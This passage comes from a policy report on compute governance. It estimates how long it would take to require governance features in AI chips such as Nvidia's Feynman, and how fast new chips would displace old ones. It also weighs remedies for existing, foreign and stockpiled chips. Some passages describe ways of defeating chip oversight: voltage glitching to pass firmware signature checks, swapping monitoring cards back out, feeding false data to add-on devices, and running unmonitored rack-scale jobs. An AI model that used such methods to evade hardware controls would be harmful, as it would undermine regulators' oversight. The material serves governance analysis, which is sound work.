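The Feynman row is the important one. If Nvidia ships Feynman in the second half of 2028 and needs about as long after tape-out as it did for Rubin, it has to send the design to the factory between the middle and the end of 2027. A requirement made in January 2027 would come less than a year before tape-out, with most of the logic already written, and one made in December 2027 would probably come after tape-out.

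Nvidia had also settled much of Feynman's overall design by March 2026. According to Jon Peddie Research (2026), the chip will stack its dies (separate pieces of silicon), use custom memory, and be the first Nvidia chip made with TSMC's A16 process. Choices like these determine where everything else can go, so adding a security block later might mean moving circuits on more than one layer.

Some observers think Feynman could still change. Huang resigned in November 2026, and UDN's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* described doubts among Taiwan's chip suppliers about whether Nvidia would keep to his specifications and timetable. If Nvidia reopened the architecture, a new function would have a better chance of being included. But these doubts are mostly outside Nvidia, and suppliers can be unsure about a design that Nvidia's engineers have already fixed.

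A late launch wouldn't necessarily help either. UDN reported that a shortage of the newest memory chips had pushed Rubin's main volume from the end of 2026 into the first half of 2027, though that is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's account of a record start. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis claimed that circuit board problems had delayed Kyber, the rack that was to hold 144 Rubin Ultra packages, from 2027 to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but did not address the Kyber report (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Neither problem, if real, would reopen the design of the chip itself, but a delay to the rack could leave time to improve a tamper-evident housing around it.

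So a large function required in 2027 would first appear in about 2030, and a moderate one perhaps in 2029. The Next Platform considers a "Feynman Ultra" likely, but Nvidia hasn't confirmed one. Older designs would also remain on sale. Nvidia introduced a Rubin chip for scientific simulation in November 2026, but it won't be available until 2028, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). In the quarter to October 2026, four years after launching its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China.

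After the main chip's design is frozen, governance features can still be added in parts outside it. Besides the network controller, Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the management controller, a small processor that looks after the hardware on the board. Another option is a separate device in an expansion slot. Each tray of an NVL72 rack has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty, and Nvidia already lets other firms' devices read the AI chip's memory directly. A team could design such a device independently of the chip's schedule. But an owner could remove it more easily than a block inside the chip, and might be able to feed it false data, because the data reaches it through several other components.

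### The estimate of one to four years

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a hardware change to all leading AI chip designs would take one to four years from when the manufacturers begin active work. They call the estimate rough and support it with a footnote, where they write that Nvidia doesn't publicise its design timelines but that "some sources" put major architectural changes at three years from design to rollout. They don't identify the sources.

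O'Gara and colleagues also say that significant changes to an AI chip's design could take several years to reach production, but Petrie is one of their co-authors, so this isn't independent support. The public dates for Nvidia's Rubin chip are better evidence. Rubin reached production at least 11 months after tape-out and more than two years after Nvidia first named it, so three years for a major change is plausible.

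The low end of the range is harder to defend for a new function inside the main chip. At least 11 months pass between tape-out and shipments, so a one-year schedule would leave almost no time for design or verification. One year might be enough for a part added to the circuit board, or for a function that designers had already included for another reason. It would be very short for "all leading designs", because Google, Amazon, AMD and Microsoft have their own schedules and the work would take as long as the slowest of them needed.

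The high end may be too low for a function that needs a new architecture. Suppose a firm starts a new architecture every two years and takes three years to bring each one to market. A feature that is ready just as planning begins ships three years later, while one that is ready just after the plan closes waits almost two years for the next one and ships after nearly five. A feature that is ready at a random moment would take four years on average. The range of three to five years depends on these assumptions, but it shows that the timing of a requirement can matter as much as the difficulty of the engineering.

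### Security blocks that reached products

OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source security projects, have public start dates, so they allow a rough check on development time. Google and lowRISC, a non-profit engineering company in Cambridge, England, announced OpenTitan in November 2019. OpenTitan is a design for a small chip that checks a computer's firmware and protects its keys, and anyone can inspect it. The partners announced the first commercial chips in February 2024. The Taiwanese manufacturer Nuvoton began production a year later, more than five years after the project was announced. The first planned use was in Google's Chromebook laptops.

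The comparison could overstate or understate the time a governance feature would need. The OpenTitan team was designing in public and from scratch, which includes work that would belong to the earlier development stage for a governance feature. But OpenTitan is a separate chip, so its designers didn't have to fit it into a much larger processor or wait for anyone else's design freeze.

Caliptra is closer to what a mandate would require. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in October 2022 as a shared security block to go inside data-centre processors. The first complete version came out in 2024, about a year and a half later. The companies then had to build it into their own products, which they expected to start selling after roughly another two years, in about 2026. The four companies wanted Caliptra for commercial reasons and controlled the chips it would go into, so a feature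 they had less reason to want would probably take longer.

Nvidia's protected computing on the H100 shows that the circuits for a feature can be ready well before the feature is usable. The circuits must have been in the design before Nvidia announced the chip in March 2022, so on a three-year cycle the work began in about 2019 or 2020. Nvidia opened the feature for general use on single chips in April 2024, two years after the announcement, because the software took longer than the chip. A version that covers a whole rack came only with Rubin, in 2026. Even if a mandate put the circuits into a chip generation on time, regulators might therefore still have to wait for the software.

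### Why the chips for China were quick

Nvidia has responded to government rules much faster than these cases suggest. The export rules of October 2022 covered chips that had both high processing power and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes a second or more. That included the A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia had some warning, since US officials had restricted the A100 by letter in August. By March 2023 it had introduced the H800, a similar version of the H100.

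In October 2023 the government dropped the test of link speed and set stricter limits on processing power, which covered both chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, a Hopper chip with far fewer arithmetic units switched on. The company was taking orders by early 2024 and shipping in volume by the middle of the year, about nine months after the rules changed.

Nvidia could move this fast because it was removing capability from chips it already made. Manufacturers routinely switch off parts of a chip after testing it, usually by blowing tiny fuses, because some parts come out faulty. Even a full-strength H100 has some of its arithmetic units switched off. Nvidia could slow the links or switch off more units without a new architecture or new masks. It still had to test the new versions and, for the H20, change the memory and packaging.

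A regulator could use the same method for a fixed limit, such as a cap on the speed of links between exported chips, and expect results within months. It could also require manufacturers to turn on security functions that a chip already contains. But blowing fuses can't add a meter that resists interference by the chip's owner or a sensor that detects tampering. If the design lacks those circuits, the manufacturer has to wait for a generation whose architecture can still be changed.

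## How fast new chips displace old ones

If the world keeps adding AI computing power at its 2026 pace, chips with a governance feature would make up 90% of the total roughly two and a half to three years after they go on sale. Their share would rise mainly because new chips are added, and scrapping old ones would contribute little. If computing power were added more slowly, the wait would therefore be longer, possibly five years or more.

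### Ways to count coverage

Coverage is the share of computing power in use that comes from chips with the feature enabled. A chip whose owner has disabled the feature counts in the total but not towards coverage, and a chip in a warehouse counts towards neither until someone installs it.

While a feature is spreading, the share of chips that have it is much lower than the share of computing power that does. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to about 2.3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips sold in their first year, from October 2024 to September 2025. That was 25% of all the AI chips Nvidia had sold since the start of 2022. But each Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, so Blackwell made up 54% of the computing power. Slow chips can distort a count even more. In the first quarter of 2025, the H20, the weakened chip for China, was 30% of the AI chips Nvidia sold but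 3% of the computing power.

How fast new chips displace old ones also depends on how computing power is measured. H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, low-precision arithmetic that developers commonly use to run models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls this an imperfect proxy, since real performance can differ from the specification. Epoch has since built an index that also reflects a chip's memory and its links to other chips. According to its *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. New chips therefore displace old ones sooner if a regulator cares mainly about how many AI agents the world can run.

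A narrower count includes only computing power fit for frontier training, so old chips drop out of it while they still work. There is no agreed definition of "fit for frontier training", but one option is to count only clusters at least a tenth as powerful as the largest. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a record-holding data centre falls below a tenth of the new record in just under two years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling time of nine months for the leading systems, which would make it two and a half years.

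The narrower count makes sense if the danger moves with the frontier, as it might for a rule meant to keep a rival from catching up. It makes less sense for a treaty that caps training at a fixed number of operations, because a cluster of old chips can still reach that number. Old clusters also stay useful to leading developers. Colossus 1 took the record in September 2024, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Much of the computing power that someone could redirect to training is outside the leading laboratories, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together use only 20 to 30% of the total. The calculations below therefore count all installed computing power.

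### A formula for coverage

Suppose the installed base has computing power K, which grows at a steady continuous rate g. K then multiplies by e^g each year, where e is about 2.718. A base that doubles every year has a g of 0.69, and one that triples has a g of 1.10. Owners also retire a constant fraction d of the base each year. To replace those chips and keep the base growing at rate g, they have to buy new computing power at a rate of (g + d)K a year.

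A share f of the new computing power is subject to the rule and carries the feature. The computing power with the feature gains f(g + d)K a year from purchases, and retirement removes a fraction d of it. Coverage, C, is that computing power divided by K. Because K is growing, a given amount of covered computing power is a shrinking share of the total, and this dilution lowers coverage by g × C a year. Together:

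Yearly change in C = f(g + d) − (d × C) − (g × C) = (g + d)(f − C)

Coverage rises towards f, and the remaining gap shrinks at the rate g + d. If no chips have the feature at the start, the solution is:

C(t) = f(1 − e^(−(g + d)t))

Here t is the number of years since all chips subject to the rule began shipping with the feature. When f is 1, reaching 90% takes 2.30/(g + d) years, where 2.30 is the natural logarithm of 10. Reaching 50% takes about a third as long, and reaching 99% takes twice as long, which is a problem for treaties that need nearly complete coverage.

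Coverage cannot rise above the share f, which is below 1 when the rule doesn't reach some chipmakers or buyers. If f is 0.85, coverage never gets to 90%. Even a value slightly below 1 slows coverage. With computing power growing 2.6-fold a year and no chips retired, 90% coverage takes 2.4 years if f is 1 and 3.1 years if f is 0.95.

The formula starts the clock when the old designs are no longer on sale, but chipmakers usually sell old and new designs side by side for a while. If the share of new chips with the feature rises evenly from zero to all of them over R years, coverage runs behind the formula by:

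Delay = ln((e^(kR) − 1)/(kR))/k, where k = g + d

With a one-year ramp and 2.6-fold growth, the delay is about six and a half months. When growth is slow, the delay is almost exactly half the ramp.

Nvidia's recent chip generations have taken about a year to make up nearly all of the computing power it sells. In Epoch AI's sales estimates, Hopper chips rose from 8% of the computing power Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2022 to 92% a year later. Blackwell rose faster, from 41% in its first quarter to 95% in its fourth. Over those four quarters, the total computing power Nvidia had sold since 2022 grew 3.1-fold, and Blackwell reached 54% of that total. If Nvidia had switched to Blackwell instantly, the share would have been 68%. It would have reached 54% in about eight months, so the gradual switch caused a delay of about four months.

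Other vendors' launch schedules and installation time add to the delay. Blackwell made up 54% of the computing power Nvidia had sold, but only about 35% of the total sold by the five vendors in Epoch's data, so a feature that arrived first in Nvidia's chips would reach the rest of the market only as other firms launched chips with it. By Epoch AI's estimate, vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The feature's share among running chips would trail its share among sold chips by the same one or two quarters.

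### Worked cases

The following cases are illustrative arithmetic. They all assume that f is 1 and that the switch is instant.

If computing power doubles every 10 months and no chips retire, g is 0.83 and 90% coverage takes 2.8 years. The old chips keep the same computing power while the total grows, so they make up a tenth of the total once it has grown tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings of 10 months each.

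Suppose the stock is flat, so owners buy only enough chips to replace those they retire. If every chip lasts exactly six years and owners bought at a constant rate in the past, they replace a sixth of the stock each year. Coverage then reaches 90% after 5.4 years and 100% after six.

If owners instead retire a constant one-sixth of the stock each year, regardless of age, 90% coverage takes 13.8 years. Purchases and the six-year average lifespan are the same in both cases. But when every chip lasts exactly six years, every chip retired in the first six years lacks the feature. Under random retirement, a growing share of the retired chips already have it, and replacing those doesn't increase coverage. After six years of random retirement, 37% of the old chips are still running.

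Real retirement is somewhere in between. Random failures resemble the constant rate, while a company that replaces a whole data centre at once is closer to the fixed lifetime. With a fixed lifetime of L years and steady growth, the base contains only the purchases of the past L years, and for t up to L the formula becomes:

C(t) = f(1 − e^(−gt))/(1 − e^(−gL))

This table gives the years to 90% coverage at different growth rates, again with f at 1:

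| Yearly growth in computing power | No retirement | Every chip lasts exactly six years | One-sixth retired every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 2.6-fold | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Doubling | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 1.2-fold | 12.6 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| None | Never | 5.4 | 13.8 |

At high growth rates the three columns are close together, because growth shrinks the old chips' share before many of them wear out. In the upper rows, the constant rate displaces old chips slightly faster than the fixed lifetime does. When the base has been growing fast, most of the old chips are a year or two old, so few of them reach the end of a fixed six-year lifetime during the rollout.

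### What past chip generations show

Nvidia's earlier chip generations can be used to test the formula, because a governance feature introduced with a new generation would have spread as fast as the chips did. Epoch AI estimated the computing power of Nvidia's installed data-centre chips by generation, up to the end of 2024. It started from a list of AI clusters with known chip types and start dates, valued their chips at estimated prices, and compared the total with Nvidia's data-centre revenue, assuming that 80% of the revenue came from chips and the rest from networking equipment. The listed clusters accounted for only about a fifth of the spending, so Epoch scaled the figures up, assuming that the missing clusters had the same mix of chips. It then subtracted chips that had probably failed.

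Nvidia's installed computing power grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.2 to 2.5. That is close to the worked case with a doubling every 10 months. The table uses Epoch's figures to show how fast each generation and its successors took over. The Blackwell row instead uses Epoch's estimates of chips sold since 2022, so it leaves out the time needed to install them.

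| Generation | First appears | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) or newer | Second quarter of 2020 | 49% | 79% | 91% |
| Hopper (H100) or newer | First quarter of 2023 | 49% | 77% after 21 months | No data |
| Blackwell | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 54% | No data | No data |
| Formula, 2.3-fold growth, instant switch | | 57% | 81% | 92% |

The formula gives a higher figure than Epoch's in the first year, as expected, because Nvidia kept selling the older chips. By the third year the two figures nearly match. This is encouraging, but it isn't a fully independent check, because Epoch's figures depend on assumed chip lifetimes and a scaled-up sample.

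Petrie and Aarne used this data to make the best-known estimate of turnover. They estimate that an old generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new generation launches. They refer to Epoch's chart but don't state the share of computing power at which they consider a generation no longer useful.

Counting older chips as displaced once newer ones make up 90% of the total reproduces most of the range of 2.7 to 3.9 years. Nvidia launched Ampere in May 2020, and older chips fell below a tenth of the total about three years later. Nvidia announced Hopper in March 2022, and chips older than Hopper still made up 23% at the end of 2024. If the total had kept growing 2.3-fold a year, their share would have fallen to 10% a year later, about 3.8 years after the announcement. Hopper took longer partly because almost a year passed between the announcement and the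 first clusters in Epoch's data. The time to displacement therefore depends on whether it is measured from the announcement or from when the chips are running.

The estimate also concerns usefulness for frontier training, while the chart shows shares of all installed computing power. Developers tend to put their newest chips in their largest clusters, so an old generation probably leaves frontier training before it falls to a tenth of the total. If so, 2.7 to 3.9 years is a better estimate of how long new chips take to cover nearly all of the installed base than of how long old chips matter for frontier training.

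Epoch's summary of the same data also reports that older generations tend to fall below half of the total about four years after their introduction. That figure is easy to mistake for the one above, but it counts from the old generation's introduction. The timeline for a rule would start when the replacement generation is introduced, typically two years or more later.

### The newest growth figures

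Growth has changed a good deal since Petrie and Aarne wrote, and estimates made at different times imply different waits:

| Epoch AI's estimate | Yearly growth | Years to 90% (instant switch, no retirement) |
|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia computing power, 2019 to 2024 | 2.3-fold | 2.8 |
| Computing power sold by the main vendors, 2022 to 2025 | 3.3-fold | 1.9 |
| Computing power sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 2.5 |
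| Computing power, over the latest year (published November 2026) | 2.6-fold | 2.4 |

Epoch AI's 3.3-fold figure, from January 2026, has a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which gives waits of 1.6 to 2.3 years. It includes the 2023 surge, when additions of computing power grew about sixfold after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If quarterly sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed base eventually grows at the same rate, so the last two rows of the table are the most relevant now. With a one-year ramp, both give a wait of about three years.

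Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence for this isn't statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests that the apparent slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Rubin shipments began the following quarter and may raise the next estimate. Google's suppliers are also speeding up. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, which helps Google make them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by only about 65%.

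The newest breakdown by chip generation is from late October 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Blackwell then made up 56% of the computing power Nvidia had sold since 2022, and that the latest Blackwell version, the B300, made up most of what Nvidia was selling. If Nvidia's total has since grown 2.6-fold and it has sold few older chips, Blackwell and newer chips would have reached about 83% of the total by October 2026. At that growth rate, they would pass 90% in spring 2027, a little over two and a half years after Blackwell's first sales.

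If a regulator instead counts capacity for running AI agents, the 4.6-fold growth shortens the wait to about a year and a half. That growth figure covers a single year, so it could easily change with the next generation of chips.

### How long chips last

Estimates of an AI chip's working life range from about one year to more than nine. In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar (2025) estimates one to three years, while companies spread the cost over five to six years in their accounts. Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, is concerned that the longer accounting period makes large AI firms' profits look higher than they are. He bases his estimate partly on an unnamed Google architect's judgment that a GPU under a typical AI workload lasts one to two years, and three at most. He also argues that new chips soon make old ones uneconomic, since Nvidia's Blackwell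 systems run models four to five times as fast as the H100.

The first reason rests on a single anonymous source. The second shows at most that a chip's original owner may want to replace it, and another company may then buy it. For measuring coverage, a chip counts as retired only when nobody uses it. Epoch AI concluded that second-hand chips had a limited effect. If owners sell their chips after three years while the total grows 2.3-fold a year, chips that old make up less than a twelfth of the total.

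Two sets of failure records used by Epoch's researchers suggest that chips last longer. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 Nvidia GPUs in the Titan supercomputer for six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while training Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or about one failure every nine years per GPU. Operators can often put a failed GPU back into service, so both figures are lower bounds on a chip's life. Epoch took the middle of the range, five years, as its default. When its researchers repeated the analysis with three and with nine years, growth stayed at 2.3-fold a year.

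This uncertainty matters a lot for a flat stock and very little for a growing one:

| Every chip lasts exactly | Years to 90% with a flat stock | Years to 90% with 2.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 years | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 years | 8.1 | 2.4 |

Assuming that chips last nine years rather than three adds more than five years to the wait for new chips to displace old ones if the stock is flat, but about five months if it is growing at the present rate. A regulator can therefore plan with a rough estimate of chip lifetimes while growth continues, but needs a much better one if growth stops.

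Chip lifetimes matter even during fast growth if a treaty sets a fixed cap on training runs, because growth lowers the share of old chips without removing any of them. Growth of 2.6-fold would bring the total from about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to roughly 50 million at the end of 2026. If every chip sold after that had the feature and nothing retired, coverage would reach 90% in 2029, but the 50 million would all still be running without it, enough for 500 clusters of 100,000 H100s. Such a treaty could not rely on growth, and would have to wait for the old chips to wear out or find some other way to deal with them.

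### If building slows

Petrie and Aarne warn that their estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years would lengthen if growth slowed. They are unsure whether exponential growth can continue past 2030, because AI chips would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

This warning is more serious because a large function required in 2027 would reach Nvidia's chips only in about 2030, so what matters is growth after that. If the 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 kept growing 2.6-fold a year, there would be about 880 million at the end of 2029. A B300 draws 1,400 watts and does the work of 2.5 H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. At that efficiency, the 880 million would need about 970 gigawatts, around twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. Even if new chips did twice as much work per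 watt, they would need as much as the entire country uses now. The installed base is therefore unlikely to still be growing 2.6-fold a year when the first chips with such a feature go on sale.

Suppose that growth slows during the rollout, from 2.6-fold in the first year to twofold in the second, 1.5-fold in the third and 1.2-fold a year after that. Coverage would reach 62% after one year and 81% after two, much as it would without a slowdown. But if no chips retired, reaching 90% would require tenfold growth, which would take 4.4 years instead of 2.4. If every chip lasted exactly six years, retirements of the oldest chips would shorten the wait to about 3.7 years. Early progress would look reassuring because almost all of the delay would come in the last ten or fifteen percentage points.

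Assuming a completely flat stock is probably too pessimistic, because owners who replace old chips with the same number of new ones still gain computing power. Nvidia's B200 does about 2.5 times the work of the H100, announced two years earlier, and draws 1.7 times as much power. If electricity were the limit and new chips kept improving at that rate per watt, computing power would still grow about 1.2-fold a year with no new power supply. If chips last six years, reaching 90% coverage would then take about five years, twice as long as at the 2026 growth rate.

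A collapse in spending would slow the rise in coverage even more. If companies stopped buying AI chips, coverage would rise only as old chips wore out before new ones. Random failures would not raise it, because they would remove old and new chips at the same rate. Owners would also have a reason to keep old chips running longer, since they would not be buying better ones. The formula has separate terms for growth and retirement, but a slump could reduce both at once.

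## Chips that a rule on new production does not reach

A rule that every new AI chip must carry a governance feature leaves out three groups of chips. Most will be chips bought before the rule took effect. These come to roughly 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and far more by about 2030, when a large hardware function required in 2027 would first go on sale. Designers outside the rule's reach, mainly in China, will also keep making chips without the feature. Finally, buyers who dislike the feature can stockpile chips without it before the deadline.

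### Chips already in use

A firmware update is the quickest way to add governance features to existing chips, and the cheapest per chip. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that basic location checks or operating licences would take months to produce this way. The chip's maker has to sign the new firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that several firms make parts for each accelerator, so if the main designer refused, a regulator might be able to work with another supplier.

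The owner also has to install the update. Once a chip needs an operating licence to run, a regulator can force later updates by setting a minimum firmware version in each licence. But today's chips don't need a licence, so they will keep working if their owners never install the first update. A cloud company that answers to a domestic regulator would probably install it, but a smuggler wouldn't.

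Existing chips also keep any weaknesses their designers left in them. In a common attack, someone loads unapproved firmware and disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly passes. Designers can guard against this by making the chip repeat the check. However, the first code a chip runs at startup is usually in memory that nobody can rewrite, so the manufacturer can't add that protection after sale.

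Retrofitted hardware takes longer but is harder to get around. A replacement for the network interface controller, the card Petrie and Aarne prefer to use, would not control the faster links inside a rack. An owner could therefore run an unmonitored job on the 72 chips of one Nvidia NVL72, equivalent to about 180 H100s. Running at full capacity for a year, they would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the gap is tolerable for a limit on large training runs.

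A bigger weakness is that an owner can swap the old card back in. Inspectors would have to check for this, or someone would have to seal the server in a tamper-evident enclosure. The start-up Tamper Sec is developing physical defences that operators can add to existing servers. Replacing the management controller instead would disrupt operators' work less, but an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

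Petrie and Aarne's estimate of two to four years for a retrofit depends on the parts fitting easily into existing hardware, which they call the main uncertainty. The estimate covers the time from the start of a funded project to deployment, and includes no figure for how long operators would then take to refit millions of servers. Forecasting AI Futures found no active flexHEG project around the start of 2026, so the two to four years can't be counted from April 2025, when the estimate was published.

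The same study gives 3.7 to 7.9 years for features built into new chips. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the longer one includes the time for new chips to displace old ones. The longer range also starts when a manufacturer begins active work, by which time others may have done much of the research.

Refitting the existing chips would be a large but feasible job. If an average chip does the work of two H100s, 50 million H100-equivalents is 25 million chips. If each server holds eight chips and takes a technician two hours to refit, the work would take about 3,500 person-years, which is small for an industry of this size. If the new hardware cost 5% of the price of a $30,000 chip, the most that Petrie and Aarne guess buyers would accept under a regulation, it would cost about $38 billion in total. Factories would also have to make 25 million cards, and operators would have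 to take working servers offline.

Regulators could also leave the old chips unchanged and monitor the buildings that house them. Concentrated ownership makes this easier. The five largest owners' share rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a census based on chipmakers' sales records, followed by a registry and random inspections. They think a census could easily find most of the chips, but that it would be very hard to find all of them or to prove that no government has a secret data centre.

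Random inspections work well for chips on the registry. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one new device in a thousand would find at least one of 1,000 compromised devices 63% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to chips that an owner has secretly moved. If 10,000 of the 25 million chips on the registry were missing, checking one in a thousand, or 25,000 chips, would reveal at least one missing chip more than 99.99% of the time.

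Operators can also give regulators evidence about what the chips are doing. Ansari reports that software trained on power, network and processor data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. He notes that training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would use more than 900 times as much. Such a site is hard to hide, but regulators can't tell from electricity use alone whether it is training AI models or forecasting the weather.

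The registry's weak point is chips that have already changed hands illegally, because sales records would list them under the wrong owner. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure includes cooling and other overheads, it is equivalent to about a million H100s, or 2% of the world total. The gigawatt figure comes from their firm's own data, and other estimates are lower. Epoch AI cites an estimate of more than 100,000 chips for 2024, with considerable uncertainty.

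Early scrapping would give the strongest protection, but only after chips with the feature are on sale. Its main drawback is lost growth. If no chips retire, making as much computing power as already exists takes one doubling time, which is about nine months at the 2026 growth rate of 2.6-fold a year and nearly four years if growth slows to 1.2-fold. During that time, all new chips would replace old ones and total computing power wouldn't grow. At $30,000 each, 25 million replacements would cost $750 billion, though a buyer would need fewer if each new chip did more work. Forecasting AI Futures guesses that replacing the chips in major data centres would take three to five years, which looks slow at present growth but reasonable for the 2030s.

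| Remedy | Time needed | Protection | Cost | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Months for a basic version | Weak against an owner with physical access | Low | Chip's maker and owner |
| New network card | 2–4 years if it fits easily | Moderate, if inspectors check that the card stays in | Up to about 5% of the chip's price | Card maker and data-centre operator |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 1–3 years | Good against an owner who fears discovery | Unknown, and repairs become harder | Operator and inspectors |
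| Monitored data centres | Can start now | Good for registered chips, none for hidden ones | Mostly inspectors' time | Operators and their governments |
| Early scrapping | About nine months of world output at 2026 growth | As good as the new chips | About the price of a new chip | Owners, who would probably want compensation |

The firmware update alone might be enough for an owner who cooperates, while a state that refuses inspectors can defeat every remedy in the table. For cases between these two, combining a registry with new network cards or seals looks like the best value, because inspectors can check the chips and the added hardware in one visit.

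### Designers outside the rule

Five designers make most of the world's AI chips. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the computing power that each shipped in the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.96 million | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

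The list omits smaller designers, such as Microsoft and the Chinese firm Cambricon. All the firms in the table except Huawei are American, so on these figures a US law covering every American designer would reach about 97% of new computing power. A law covering only Nvidia would reach about two-thirds. Nvidia's share of installed computing power is similar, at up to two-thirds according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026), but it accounts for only about half of installed chips.

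If 20% of new computing power escapes the rule, coverage can never exceed 80%. In this example, the world starts with 100 units of old computing power and grows 2.6-fold a year:

| Years after the rule | Total | With the feature | Without the feature | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 260 | 128 | 132 | 49% |
| 2 | 676 | 461 | 215 | 68% |
| 3 | 1,758 | 1,326 | 432 | 75% |
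| 4 | 4,570 | 3,576 | 994 | 78% |

The total computing power of chips without the feature grows almost tenfold in four years, even though the rule is working as written. Scrapping every old chip would immediately bring coverage to 80%, but no higher.

The wording of a law could easily create a loophole of that size. Google has mostly used its TPUs in its own data centres, so a rule that applied only to chip sales could have excluded Google's 22%. The loophole would be smaller now, because Google has begun selling TPUs to other companies. A rule on exports, such as the Chip Security Act, would not cover chips that American firms install in the United States, so it could not produce high worldwide coverage even if every exporter complied.

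Huawei's share matters much less for how quickly coverage grows. If 3% of new computing power escaped the rule, coverage would take 2.75 years to reach 90% at the 2026 growth rate, about four months longer than if none escaped, and it could never reach 99%.

### Chinese production

Huawei is far from making enough chips to change this picture. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would have 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Voronoi's shipment data put Huawei at 4.5% of Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025, so the think tank's assumptions were less generous than it thought, at least for that quarter.

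The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make it in volume, although Huawei ships memory of its own design without saying who makes it. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, planned in October 2026 to start limited production of an advanced type. According to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, only 20 to 30% of its chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader.

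Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output of computing power. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. At late-2025 market shares, that would be about 7% of the world's new computing power.

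Processor supply limits Chinese output less than memory does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 80,000 advanced wafers a month by 2027. If SMIC used all of them for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. Chinese output could therefore rise quickly if the memory shortage ended, so a regulator planning for the 2030s shouldn't assume that the 3% will last.

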